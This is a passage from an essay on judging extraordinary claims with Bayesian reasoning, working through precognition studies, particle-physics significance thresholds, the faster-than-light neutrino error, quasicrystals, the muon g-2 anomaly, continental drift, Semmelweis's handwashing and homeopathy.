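*Feeling the future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016) makes the best statistical case for Bem's claim, combining 90 experiments from 33 laboratories. The average effect was only 0.09 standard deviations, but the data were about five billion times as probable if precognition was real as if only chance was at work. If chance were the only alternative, this would turn a prior of one in a billion into odds of 5 to 1 in favour of precognition.

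But the error hypothesis also predicts a result like this. Researchers may publish their successes and forget their failures, or try several analyses and report the one that works. These habits need not involve dishonesty. Replication Index's *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018) quotes an interview in which Bem said of his earlier research that he "used data as a point of persuasion" and never really worried about whether it would replicate. This makes the error hypothesis considerably more probable than one in a billion, though it doesn't show that any particular result was wrong.

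### How often people make such claims falsely

The physicist V. Palonen thinks people are too quick to reject reports of uncommon events. In *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, Palonen models an urn from which people have reported drawing a black ball many times and a white ball once. Nobody knows how common white balls are or how often witnesses are wrong. As reports of black balls accumulate, the probability that the one report of a white ball is true approaches 50%.

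A million reports of black balls are strong evidence that white balls are rare. They are also strong evidence that witnesses are reliable, because careless witnesses would have reported a white ball by mistake much more often. After a million reports, a white ball and a mistake should each have a probability of around one in a million, so neither is the better explanation of the single report of a white ball.

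Palonen also considers cases where people have previously made false reports of white balls. With three known false reports, the probability that a new report is true falls to about 20%, and Palonen concludes that Hume's appeal to past false miracles has little force. But its force depends on how many false reports there have been. When there are very many reports of black balls, Palonen's equations give a probability of about 1/(k + 2) after k known false reports, which is about 2% for 50 false reports and about 0.1% for 1,000.

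The model assumes that people are as likely to be wrong when they report a common event as when they report an uncommon one. Palonen suspects that treating reports of uncommon events as less reliable would be a bias, unless there are clear grounds for it. There are good grounds in the case of miracles and telepathy. Hume pointed out that people enjoy surprise and wonder and like to pass on stories that excite them. Soal became famous for reporting hits, after years of reporting chance results that attracted much less attention.

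The model also treats all frequencies of white balls as equally probable at the start, so it leaves out any theory that counts against white balls. It is therefore a reasonable guide to the first report of ice that the tropical listener hears, but a poor guide to reports of precognition.

The economist Robin Hanson wrote on the blog Overcoming Bias that an extraordinary claim "is usually itself extraordinary evidence", because people seldom make such claims without good reason. He thinks people should be more sceptical when someone would be unusually likely to make the claim even if it were false. His paper *When Do Extraordinary Claims Give Extraordinary Evidence?* adds that people often have an interest in exaggerating on exciting topics. If a person's reports contain a lot of random error, an extraordinary claim from that person is more likely to be an unusual error than an unusual truth.

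Yudkowsky disagreed in the comments on Overcoming Bias. He thought that people reject reports of weak telepathy mainly because its prior is so low, and that the slogan about extraordinary claims is meant for such cases. He argued that people are less likely to lie about a cup of coffee that violates conservation of energy than about a death in the family, yet the coffee claim is much harder to believe.

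Invented numbers show how the two factors combine. Suppose a particular family tragedy has a prior of one in 10,000, and the probability that a friend would falsely claim it is one in 100,000. If the friend would certainly mention a real tragedy, the odds that the claim is true are about 10 to 1. Now suppose the friend would make a false claim about the coffee only once in ten million times, but the prior is one in a trillion. The odds are then 1 to 100,000. The friend's claim about the coffee is a hundred times stronger as evidence, but that is far too little to offset the lower prior. Yudkowsky is right about the coffee, while Hanson's advice matters most when two claims have similar priors but people make one of them falsely much more often.

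Hanson also found that extraordinary evidence can disappear as people pass it on. In his example, someone receives clear evidence of a disaster large enough to kill everyone, and the news passes through seven people, each of whom adds a little noise. Because small disasters are much more common than large ones, the final estimate is about one death. Someone at the end of a long chain should therefore try to go back to the original evidence.

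### Tests that make error improbable

More data from Soal can't persuade a sceptic with Jaynes's priors, but data that error would be very unlikely to produce could. Suppose several unconnected teams test Mrs Stewart, each with a one in a thousand chance of an error that would imitate telepathy. If three teams all find the effect, the chance that all three made such an error is one in a billion, the same as the sceptic's prior for telepathy, so the odds are even. If a fourth team also finds it, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of telepathy.

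This works only if the errors are independent. A faulty instrument, such as the one behind the faster-than-light neutrinos of 2011, can produce the same error each time researchers repeat the measurement. The 90 precognition experiments would be more than enough if their errors were independent, but if psychologists everywhere tend to publish successes, that one habit could explain all the results.

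The other way to reduce the probability of error is to design a single test that leaves little room for it. In *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) repeated Bem's first experiment in ten laboratories. Their plan had been approved in advance by 29 experts, 15 of whom accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 of whom did not. The software sent each result straight to a public website that recorded every change, so nobody could alter or hide data unnoticed. Outside auditors also checked the work.

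Participants guessed correctly in 49.89% of 37,836 trials. This result would have been about 10,000 times less probable if the true rate were 51%, well below Bem's figure, than if it were 50%, the rate expected by chance. The test could have missed a much smaller effect, such as a 50.2% rate. But if the result had been 53%, sceptics could not have blamed selective publication or an analysis chosen after the fact, and fraud would have been difficult.

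Even a well-designed test sometimes gives an odd result. Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, used the same procedures in three studies with 26,483 participants. In the first, they found no precognition, but participants did slightly worse than chance. To check this, they ran a second study with 127,000 trials, and the rate of correct guesses was again below chance, at 49.65%. A result like that would occur by luck about once in 77 times. In a third study, with 217,800 trials, the rate was 50.07%. The researchers also ran the experiments with a random number generator making the guesses and found no sign that the procedure was biased. They concluded that the second result was more plausibly a false positive than a real effect.

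Jaynes had himself made a claim that others found incredible. He and a student, G. L. Bretthorst, developed a method for estimating the frequencies in a signal that was many times more precise than the usual one. Jaynes thought other scientists would have believed a 50% improvement at once, but they found it easier to believe that the two were charlatans than that a method could be so good. He and Bretthorst won them over by giving away the computer program so doubters could try it on their own data.

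## How physicists treat results that contradict known laws

Particle physicists conventionally require an effect to reach five sigma before they call it a discovery, meaning that the measurement differs from the prediction of known physics by five standard deviations. If only known physics is at work, a random fluctuation that large in a given direction happens about once in 3.5 million tries. Lyons (2013) writes in *Discovering the Significance of 5σ* that journals are very reluctant to let authors use the word "discovery" for anything weaker.

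One in 3.5 million isn't the probability that known physics is right. To get that, a physicist also needs a prior and a likelihood ratio. When measurement errors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the likelihood ratio has an upper limit. The height of a bell curve z sigma from its centre is exp(−z²/2) times its height at the centre. The most favourable rival theory is one that predicted exactly the observed value, so

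$$\frac{P(E \mid C, K)}{P(E \mid \neg C, K)} \le e^{z^2/2}$$

| Result | Chance of a fluctuation at least this large | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 1 in 740 | 90 |
| 4 sigma | 1 in 32,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 sigma | 1 in 3.5 million | 270,000 |
| 6 sigma | 1 in a billion | 66 million |
| 8 sigma | 1 in 1,600 trillion | 80 trillion |

Most theories get a lower ratio than this, because they allow a range of values and didn't predict the observed one exactly.

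In 1950 the statistician I. J. Good suggested using Bayes' theorem in reverse, and *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) develops the idea. The method calculates how high the prior must be for the evidence to make a claim more probable than not. A five-sigma result can do this only if the prior odds were better than 1 to 270,000. A physicist who began with a credence of one in a billion should have a credence of at most about 6% after a six-sigma result, even if nothing could be wrong with the experiment.

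A five-sigma result can even favour known physics over a new theory. In an example from Lyons, known physics predicts 1 event and a new theory predicts 10. If the experiment records 10, the result is just over five sigma and the likelihood ratio is about 1.2 million in favour of the new theory. The limit above doesn't apply here because counts this small don't follow a bell curve. If the experiment runs ten times as long, the predictions become 10 and 100. A count of 31 is again just over five sigma above the known-physics prediction, but it is about 120 million times more probable under known physics than under the new theory.

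### Different thresholds for different claims

Part of the reason for requiring five sigma is historical, since many effects of three or four sigma went away when physicists collected more data. The convention also allows for low priors, for systematic errors, and for the fact that physicists look for new effects in many places. Lyons argues that these things vary too much between searches for a single threshold to make sense, and suggests a different one for each search:

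| Search | Surprising? | Systematic errors a concern? | Many places to look? | Suggested threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly | No | No | No | 3 |
| Muon g-2 anomaly | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
| Higgs boson | Medium | Medium | Yes, its mass was unknown | 5 |
| Dark energy | Yes | Yes | Yes, its strength was unknown | 5 |
| Gravitational waves | No | Yes | Enormously many | 7 |
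| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormously | Yes | No | More than 8 |

Physicists had already found top quarks in pairs, and the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and of all the forces except gravity, predicted that they would also appear singly, so it would have been surprising if they had not. Gravitational waves were also expected, but they can arrive at any time and take many forms, so a detector has many chances to record a fluctuation that looks like one. An experiment on the speed of neutrinos measures only one number. Its threshold is the highest in the table mainly because the claim is so improbable to begin with.

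Physicists can calculate how much running many searches raises the chance of a coincidental result. Hooper (2023), in *What Makes A Discovery?*, describes how the two largest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider both recorded more photon pairs than expected at a combined energy of about 750 billion electron volts. Treating one result as a confirmation of the other, Hooper puts the chance of such a coincidence at about 5 in a million. Physicists wrote roughly 500 papers about the excess. But they had carried out many thousands of searches at the collider, and with 10,000 opportunities, the chance of at least one coincidence this striking is about 5%. The excess faded as more data came in.

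By contrast, when the same two experiments reported the Higgs boson at 4.9 and 5.0 sigma in 2012, most particle physicists began calling it a discovery almost immediately. Hooper thinks this was partly because the evidence was stronger and partly because physicists had fully expected to find the Higgs, whereas nobody had expected the other particle.

Raising the threshold is a reasonable response to a low prior, since going from five sigma to eight raises the highest possible likelihood ratio about 300 million times. It is a poor response to systematic errors, which shift every measurement in the same direction, as a badly set clock does, so collecting more data doesn't average them out. If physicists have underestimated a dominant systematic uncertainty by a factor of two, a five-sigma result is really 2.5 sigma, and a fluctuation of that size is about 20,000 times as likely as a five-sigma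 one. Lyons passes on the physicist Bob Cousins's recommendation to work out how much larger the systematic uncertainty would have to be to bring a result down to five sigma, and ask whether an error of that size is plausible.

The DAMA experiment's detector records slightly more events at one time of year than at another. The difference has a significance of 8.9 sigma, and the DAMA researchers attribute it to dark matter. Hooper reports that very few physicists believe this explanation, because other dark matter experiments have found nothing. The effect is too strong to be due to chance, so the most likely cause is a systematic error that nobody has identified.

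### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. The neutrinos went from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, through 730 kilometres of rock to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would take about 2.4 milliseconds to travel that far. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reports that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have, a lead of about 18 metres.

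The team had measured the distance to within 20 centimetres, and Swiss and German metrology institutes had checked the clocks. The statistical uncertainty was 6.9 nanoseconds and the systematic uncertainty was 7.4, for a combined significance of six sigma. Cousins's test would have been a warning, because increasing the systematic uncertainty by only 35% would have reduced the result to five sigma.

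Special relativity doesn't allow a particle to accelerate past the speed of light, and astronomers had also timed neutrinos over a much longer distance. In 1987 they saw a star explode about 170,000 light years away. Its neutrinos reached Earth a few hours before its light, which fits models of such explosions. Alexandre, Ellis and Mavromatos (2011), in *On the Possibility of Superluminal Neutrino Propagation*, calculated that at the speed OPERA had measured, the neutrinos would have arrived about four years before the light.

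The supernova didn't rule out the claim completely, because its neutrinos had roughly a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's. *Interpreting OPERA results on superluminal neutrino* (2011) points out that only energetic neutrinos might travel faster than light. But Alexandre and colleagues found that the effect would then have to grow faster than the square of the energy, and OPERA's data gave no sign of such growth. Its lower-energy neutrinos were about 55 nanoseconds early and its higher-energy ones about 68, a difference well within the uncertainty.

 

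Cohen and Glashow (2011), in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*, found that the faster-than-light speed OPERA reported for neutrinos conflicted with the energies it measured. A neutrino travelling faster than light should emit pairs of electrons and positrons, losing about three quarters of its energy each time. At the claimed speed, few if any neutrinos with more than 12.5 billion electron volts would have reached Italy, yet the ones OPERA timed averaged 17 billion. The argument depends on the usual conservation of energy and momentum, so a defender of the claim would have had to modify those laws too, and each modification makes the claim less probable.

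In its report, the OPERA team called the neutrinos' early arrival an anomaly, promised to keep looking for unknown systematic effects, and wrote that "we deliberately do not attempt any theoretical or phenomenological interpretation". CERN, in *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, described the measurement as "at odds with well-established laws of nature" and asked for independent measurements. The theorist Alan Kostelecky told Inside Science that he would be delighted if the effect were real, but that however good the OPERA experiment was, he would stay sceptical until an independent one confirmed the result.

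The team then repeated the measurement with a different beam. CERN had been sending neutrinos in pulses lasting 10.5 microseconds, so nobody knew exactly when each neutrino had left, and the team had to compare the shape of the pulses with the arrival times of more than 15,000 neutrinos. In the autumn of 2011 CERN sent pulses only 3 nanoseconds long. The 20 neutrinos that the team used arrived an average of 62.1 nanoseconds early. This ruled out a mistake in comparing the shapes, but the test relied on the same clocks as the first measurement.

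The error was in the clocks. An optical fibre 8.3 kilometres long carried the time from a GPS receiver on the surface to OPERA's main clock underground. During checks that winter, the team found a loose connector, which let less light through and delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds. The underground clock was behind, so it recorded the neutrinos as arriving too early. The team had measured the delay in the fibre to within a nanosecond in 2006 and 2007, before the connector came loose. The underground clock also ran slightly fast, which made the neutrinos seem to arrive later and hid part of the error.

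Physicists dated the fault using particles from cosmic rays, some of which pass through OPERA and then another detector, LVD, about 160 metres away. The time difference between the detectors jumped in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when the team reconnected the fibre, so the fault had affected all the data behind the claim.

Meanwhile, physicists at ICARUS, a neighbouring experiment with its own timing system, had measured seven neutrinos from the short pulses. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012) reports that they arrived within 0.3 nanoseconds of the time expected for light, with uncertainties of 4.9 and 9.0 nanoseconds. In May 2012 four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, timed a new beam and got results consistent with the speed of light. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012) gives OPERA's new difference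 from light's expected arrival time as 0.6 nanoseconds, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.4 and a systematic uncertainty of 3.0. CERN's research director, Sergio Bertolucci, said the result was "what we all expected deep down".

A threshold of eight sigma would have stopped the original claim, but only because the measurement was fairly imprecise. With the uncertainties of May 2012, an error of 60 nanoseconds would have looked like a 20-sigma effect. The seven neutrinos from ICARUS were better evidence about neutrino speed than thousands more from OPERA would have been, because a loose connector in OPERA couldn't affect them.

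### The accelerating universe

Physicists accepted another great surprise within a few years. In 1998 two rival teams of astronomers, led by Saul Perlmutter and Brian Schmidt, announced that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Most cosmologists had expected gravity to be slowing it down. Both teams measured distances using a type of exploding star that always reaches nearly the same true brightness, so one that looks fainter is farther away. Adam Riess led the analysis for Schmidt's team, which found that the distant explosions were 10 to 15% farther away than they would be in a universe with little matter and no acceleration.

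General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, already allowed for this. If a is the scale of the universe (which doubles when the distances between galaxies double) and ρ is the density of matter, the theory gives

$$\frac{\ddot a}{a} = -\frac{4\pi G}{3}\rho + \frac{\Lambda c^2}{3}$$

The left side is positive when the expansion speeds up. G is the strength of gravity, c is the speed of light, and Λ is the cosmological constant, which Einstein introduced in 1917 and later abandoned. Matter slows the expansion, but a large enough Λ outweighs it. Cosmologists had usually set Λ to zero, though no experiment had shown that it was zero. Some had argued in the mid-1990s that a positive value would explain why the oldest stars seemed older than the universe.

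This made the prior for a positive cosmological constant far higher than the prior for faster-than-light neutrinos. Riess and colleagues found a positive constant at 3.0 or 4.0 sigma, depending on how they analysed the supernovae. At three sigma the likelihood ratio is at most 90, which can raise prior odds of 1 to 10 to 9 to 1 but would leave a claim that starts at one in a billion very improbable.

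Error was still a serious possibility even though the teams worked separately. Dust between the galaxies could have dimmed the explosions for both, or explosions long ago could have been fainter than recent ones. Other evidence soon made error much less likely. By 2000, measurements of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, which didn't depend on the brightness of exploding stars, indicated a total density that matter alone could not supply. A cosmological constant of about the size the two teams had found would make up the difference.

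### Crystals with a forbidden symmetry

The materials scientist Dan Shechtman had a harder time. In April 1982 he passed an electron beam through a rapidly cooled aluminium-manganese alloy and saw a pattern of sharp spots that looked the same after a tenth of a turn. Crystallographers took sharp spots to mean a crystal, but they had a theorem that no crystal can have tenfold symmetry, or the fivefold symmetry that would produce such a pattern.

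The proof that a repeating pattern cannot have fivefold symmetry is short. Suppose that the shortest step between equivalent points in a repeating pattern has length 1. If the pattern looks the same after a fifth of a turn, there must be steps of length 1 in five evenly spaced directions. Taking one of these steps and then another at 144 degrees to it leads to an equivalent point only 0.62 from the start, which contradicts the assumption that the shortest step is 1.

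The theorem is correct, and Shechtman's alloy doesn't violate it, because the arrangement of its atoms never repeats exactly. The mathematician Roger Penrose had found tiles that cover a plane in an orderly way without repeating, and in 1982 the crystallographer Alan Mackay showed that such an arrangement could produce sharp spots with tenfold symmetry. Shechtman had refuted the assumption that every solid that produces sharp spots has a repeating structure. That assumption had held for every crystal scientists had examined in the previous 70 years, but nobody had proved it.

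Many scientists therefore treated a result that contradicted an assumption as if it contradicted a theorem. The head of Shechtman's research group asked him to leave, and a journal rejected his first paper. He and three colleagues published the result in November 1984. Within weeks the physicists Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt published a theory of such structures, which they called quasicrystals, and other laboratories soon made more of them.

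The best-known opponent was the chemist Linus Pauling, who argued that several ordinary crystals had grown together and produced a pattern that only looked like the forbidden symmetry. This was a reasonable explanation, since crystals often grow together this way, but Shechtman had looked for them under the microscope and found none. In 1987 researchers grew quasicrystals large enough to study with X-rays, which persuaded most of the remaining doubters. Pauling remained opposed until his death in 1994. By then the International Union of Crystallography had changed its definition of a crystal to no longer require a repeating structure.

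Scientists accepted the accelerating universe sooner than quasicrystals, partly because the two results conflicted with known theory in different ways. Cosmologists could see at once which term in their equations the new result required, while crystallographers first had to notice that their theorem had a premise that might be false. Acceptance also came sooner because two teams announced the acceleration at almost the same time, whereas Shechtman was alone for two years. The neutrino claim had neither advantage, since no accepted theory could accommodate it and the first independent measurement contradicted it.

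### The muon anomaly and a disputed prediction

A measurement can also appear to contradict a theory because physicists have miscalculated what the theory predicts. The muon is a short-lived relative of the electron, about 207 times as heavy, and it behaves like a tiny magnet. The number g describes the magnet's strength. The simplest quantum theory gives exactly 2, and the small excess, g-2, comes from particles that briefly appear and vanish around the muon. Undiscovered particles would also contribute, and muons are about 43,000 times as sensitive as electrons to such particles if they are heavy (Gorringe 2026, *Precision Muon Physics*).

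The result of an experiment at Brookhaven that finished in 2001 differed from the Standard Model's prediction by 2.5 sigma, and later calculations raised the discrepancy to more than three. Physicists then moved the experiment's magnet to Fermilab for a more precise measurement. The first Fermilab result, in 2021, brought the discrepancy to 4.2 sigma, which met the threshold Lyons had suggested for a discovery. Lyons had reasoned that, almost by definition, any significant deviation from the Standard Model's value would indicate new physics. This is true only if physicists have calculated that value correctly.

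The difficult part of the calculation is the contribution of quarks and the strong force that binds them. For decades physicists inferred it from experiments in which electrons collide with positrons. More recently they have calculated it directly by simulating quarks on a grid in space and time, a method called lattice QCD. An international group of theorists based its 2020 prediction on the collision data. *The Muon Magnetic Moment and Physics Beyond the Standard Model* (2025) describes how one team's lattice calculation disagreed with that prediction and several other teams then confirmed the new value. The group's updated prediction, in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2025), uses lattice calculations for this contribution.

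The anomaly has disappeared. The average of the experimental results, including Fermilab's final one, puts half of g-2 at 0.001165920715, and the 2025 prediction is 0.00116592033, a difference of about 0.6 sigma. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026) calls the two "fully compatible". The same average is more than five sigma from the 2020 prediction. The theorists published their new number six days before Fermilab announced its final result, so they couldn't have adjusted it to fit that result. But they already knew Fermilab's earlier results, which were close to the final one.

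Most physicists were right not to announce a discovery. In 2023 Hooper noted that the anomaly was at or near five sigma but was not considered a discovery, and he thought the most likely cause was an underestimated uncertainty in the prediction. As with Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, the measurement conflicted with a theory combined with a further assumption, which was much less secure than the theory.

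The agreement doesn't rule out new particles with a small effect on the muon, because the measurement is 4.3 times as precise as the prediction. It is also unknown why the older method gave a different answer. Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don’t Add Up* (2026) reports that the old calculations still seem valid, which shifts suspicion to the collision experiments that supplied their data. Several of those experiments measured the same process, but their results differ by more than their stated uncertainties allow, so at least some of them probably contain undiscovered errors.

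## Absence of a known mechanism

Suppose that people in a valley chew the bark of a local tree to bring down fevers, and a doctor objects that the treatment has no known mechanism. The doctor may only mean that no chemist has ever examined the bark. The objection is stronger if chemists have examined it and found nothing that would lower a fever. It is far stronger if the villagers say that the bark also works from inside a sealed steel box in the next valley, because no force known to physicists could carry the effect.

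"No known mechanism" can therefore mean that nobody has looked for a mechanism, that a search has failed to find one, or that accepted theory rules out every candidate. To compare these states, list the mechanisms that could produce a claimed effect H as M₁, M₂ and so on, and let U stand for any mechanism nobody has thought of. If H is true, it comes about in one of these ways, so

$$P(H) = \sum_i P(H \text{ through } M_i) + P(H \text{ through } U)$$

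(If several mechanisms contribute, the case counts under the main one.) U is a catch-all, like the "something else" in a doctor's diagnosis.

If nobody has looked for a mechanism, no term in the sum changes. The doctor should start from the rate at which folk remedies for fever turn out to work, and has no reason yet to go below it. A failed search reduces the terms for the mechanisms it would probably have found. If a theory T rules out every mechanism, all the terms are zero unless T is false, so H can be no more probable than the falsity of T, as with any claim that conflicts with a theory. For a perpetual motion machine, conflict with physics and the lack of a possible mechanism are therefore the same reason for doubt and should be counted once.

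That limit applies only if T also rules out U. Nobody can check unimagined mechanisms one by one, so ruling out U requires a general law, such as the conservation of energy, rather than a proof that one particular design fails.

### What a failed search shows

Let d be the probability that a search would have found the mechanism if H were true. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(H \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{(1-d)\,P(H)}{1 - d\,P(H)}$$

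Suppose a pharmacologist gives the bark a 30% chance of working. A quick test for the most common fever-reducing compounds would identify the active ingredient in only 20% of barks that work. If the test finds nothing, the credence falls from 0.30 to 0.24/0.94, or about 0.26. If the pharmacologist instead ran a full analysis that would identify the ingredient in 95% of barks that work, and it found nothing, the credence would fall to 0.015/0.715, or about 0.02.

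| Chance that the search would have found the mechanism | Credence afterwards, starting from 30% | Credence afterwards, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 88% |
| 50% | 18% | 82% |
| 95% | 2% | 31% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 8% |

The right-hand column is for a bark that has already done well in trials. Strong direct evidence can easily outweigh a failed search for a mechanism, especially a poor search. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand general anaesthesia, as Howick (2011) points out in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*. This gap in understanding did not lead anyone to doubt that anaesthetics make patients unconscious.

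People who object that nobody has found a mechanism seldom estimate d, the probability that researchers would have found one if it existed. That probability depends on what instruments the researchers had and where they could look. In the 1920s, for example, geologists could barely observe the ocean floor.

### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had since moved thousands of kilometres. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, the same fossil plants occur on continents now separated by oceans, and old mountain belts that end at one Atlantic coast continue on the other. Wegener compared this evidence to matching the pieces of a torn newspaper and finding that the lines of print also run across the tear, as O'Hara (2018) recounts in *Continental Drift*.

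Wegener suggested two forces that might move the continents. Tidal forces from the Sun and Moon would push them west, and a slight force due to the Earth's bulge would push them towards the equator. The Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that both are far too weak. According to Holmes's *Radioactivity and Earth movements*, the tidal force would have to be ten billion times stronger, and would then stop the Earth's rotation in about a year. The force towards the equator is at most 5,000 dynes per square centimetre, about half a percent of atmospheric pressure. Wegener knew that the problem was unsolved, and wrote in 1929: "The Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared" (quoted in NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*).

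Jeffreys had ruled out two possible mechanisms for drift, tides and the force towards the equator. Suppose a geologist had given drift a credence of 30%, made up of 5% for drift through each of these mechanisms and 20% for drift through something else. Ruling out the two mechanisms lowers the credence in drift to 0.20/0.90, or about 22%. The geologist should now think drift somewhat less likely and Wegener's explanation of it almost certainly wrong.

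Jeffreys also made an argument meant to rule out drift by any force, known or unknown. He held that the rock of the ocean floor is too strong for continents to push through it. But this counts against drift only if continents move through the ocean floor, as Wegener believed. A continent and the ocean floor beside it can belong to the same rigid plate and move together. As with Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, the conflict depended on combining a physical principle with a mistaken assumption.

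By the end of the 1920s, the British geologist Arthur Holmes had proposed a better mechanism, in which heat from radioactivity keeps the rock below the crust slowly circulating and these currents drag the continents along. (John Perry had used the same kind of convection against Kelvin.) Jeffreys complained that such models didn't specify how the rock would flow, which was a fair reason to doubt them but didn't show they were impossible.

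Writers disagree about how much the lack of a mechanism contributed to the rejection of continental drift. The physicist James Trefil says that one was "conspicuously missing" from Wegener's theory. The historian Naomi Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, says it is false that geologists rejected drift because it had no mechanism, though that is the usual story. Many geologists read Holmes and thought he had found the cause. Oreskes thinks American geologists rejected drift because it conflicted with things they already accepted, including a model of how the crust floats that had very precisely predicted gravity measurements across the United States. Trefil is right about Wegener's own theory, but Holmes's proposal was in print for nearly 40 years before most geologists accepted drift, so the lack of a mechanism can't be the whole explanation.

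In the 1950s British geophysicists found that old rocks had moved relative to the Earth's magnetic poles, and by comparing rocks from India and Australia they found signs that the continents themselves had moved. The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's idea and suggested that new ocean floor forms at ridges in the middle of the oceans and spreads outwards. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, and molten rock records its direction as it solidifies, so if Hess was right, the ocean floor should carry parallel stripes magnetised in alternate directions. By 1966 scientists had found the stripes in data from ocean surveys, and within a few years the new evidence had persuaded most geologists that continents move.

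The magnetic stripes would have been good evidence even if nobody had known what moved the ocean floor, because they are hard to explain unless the floor spreads. Jeffreys was still unconvinced in 1976 because he thought the mantle was too strong for slabs of ocean floor to sink into it.

### Handwashing before germ theory

In the 1840s the maternity hospital in Vienna had two clinics, which admitted patients on alternate days for most of the week. Medical students trained in the first and midwives in the second. Far more women died in the first clinic, mostly of childbed fever, an infection that follows birth. Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor there, found an explanation after a colleague, Jakob Kolletschka, died from a cut by a student's knife during an autopsy. Kolletschka's body showed the same damage as the dead mothers' bodies. Doctors and students often came to the first clinic from autopsies,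 so Semmelweis inferred that they were carrying "cadaverous particles" on their hands. In mid-May 1847 he made them wash in a chlorine solution.

These death rates come from the figures that Semmelweis gives in *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis Of Childbed Fever* (1861):

| Period | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1841 to 1846 | 9.9% (1,989 of 20,042) | 3.9% (691 of 17,791) |
| 1846 alone | 11.4% | 2.8% |
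| 1847, with washing from mid-May | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 1848 | 1.3% (45 of 3,556) | 1.3% (43 of 3,219) |

Death rates varied a good deal from year to year, but between 1841 and 1846 the first clinic's rate never fell below 6.9%. Semmelweis also had older records. In 1822, before autopsies became central to medical training in Vienna, only 26 of 3,066 patients died.

Many leading obstetricians rejected Semmelweis's conclusion. Germ theory would have explained how an invisible trace of matter could kill, since bacteria multiply and a few are enough, but it became established only in the following decades. Semmelweis did look for a mechanism. *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case* (Scholl, 2012) describes nine experiments in which he put pus and similar fluids into the wombs of rabbits, which then died with damage like that of childbed fever. But he used large amounts and apparently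 had no untreated animals for comparison, and one opponent thought it trivial that such crude treatment made rabbits ill.

Scholl separates the claim that washing in chlorine prevents deaths from the claim that matter from corpses causes the fever. The fall in mortality in Semmelweis's figures is direct evidence for the first claim. It supports the second less directly, because traces of chlorine on the doctors' hands might have been curing the patients. A doctor in 1848 could reasonably have accepted that washing prevented deaths and still doubted that matter from corpses caused the fever. That explanation did turn out to be too narrow. In October 1847, examiners washed only with soap after examining a woman with a discharging cancer, then examined other patients, and 11 of 12 women giving birth died. Semmelweis concluded that decaying matter from living people could also cause the fever.

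The decision to wash didn't require much confidence in either claim. The first clinic had about 3,300 births a year, and its death rate was six percentage points higher than the second clinic's, or about 200 extra deaths a year. Chlorinated lime was cheap, and someone who gave washing only a 20% chance of eliminating the difference should have expected it to save about 40 lives a year.

### Homeopathy

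Homeopaths treat illness with substances diluted many times. To make a remedy labelled 30C, the maker mixes one part of the substance with 99 parts of water or alcohol, then dilutes one part of that mixture in the same way, and so on for 30 rounds in total. This dilutes the substance by a factor of 100³⁰, or 10⁶⁰.

Avogadro's number, about 6 × 10²³, is the number of molecules in a mole of a substance, which for table sugar is 342 grams. If a homeopath starts with a litre of solution containing that much sugar, the average number of sugar molecules in a litre of the final product is

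$$\frac{6 \times 10^{23}}{10^{60}} = 6 \times 10^{-37}$$

After twelve rounds of hundredfold dilution, a litre of a homeopathic remedy contains less than one molecule of the original substance on average. At 30C, which means thirty rounds, a patient would have to drink more than a million times the volume of the Sun to expect to swallow a single molecule.

This means the remedy can't work as ordinary drugs do, by its molecules acting on the body. Some homeopaths reply that water keeps a "memory" of what was in it. But the bonds between molecules in liquid water rearrange within about a trillionth of a second, and the memory would have to last for months, often on a sugar pill after the water had dried. The water would also have to keep a memory of the remedy but not of the impurities, which it contains in far larger amounts. Homeopathy doesn't violate any single law as plainly as the inventor's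 machine violates the conservation of energy, but much well-tested chemistry would have to be wrong for it to work. It therefore deserves a low credence, like the bark in the steel box. The bark that nobody has analysed deserves a much higher one, though a critic could say that it too has "no known mechanism".

The argument doesn't apply to weakly diluted products, some of which contain enough of a substance to have an effect. It is also consistent with patients feeling better after a homeopathic consultation, since many illnesses pass without treatment and attention from a sympathetic practitioner can be comforting.

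### Does medicine need mechanisms?

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that medical researchers can normally establish that one thing causes another only if they show that the two are correlated and that some mechanism accounts for the correlation. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, stresses that one need only establish that the mechanism exists, not know its details. Evidence of a mechanism is needed because correlations have many other possible explanations. The supposed effect may be the cause, a third factor may cause both, doctors may have treated the two groups differently, or the researchers may have measured so many outcomes that one was bound to correlate by chance.

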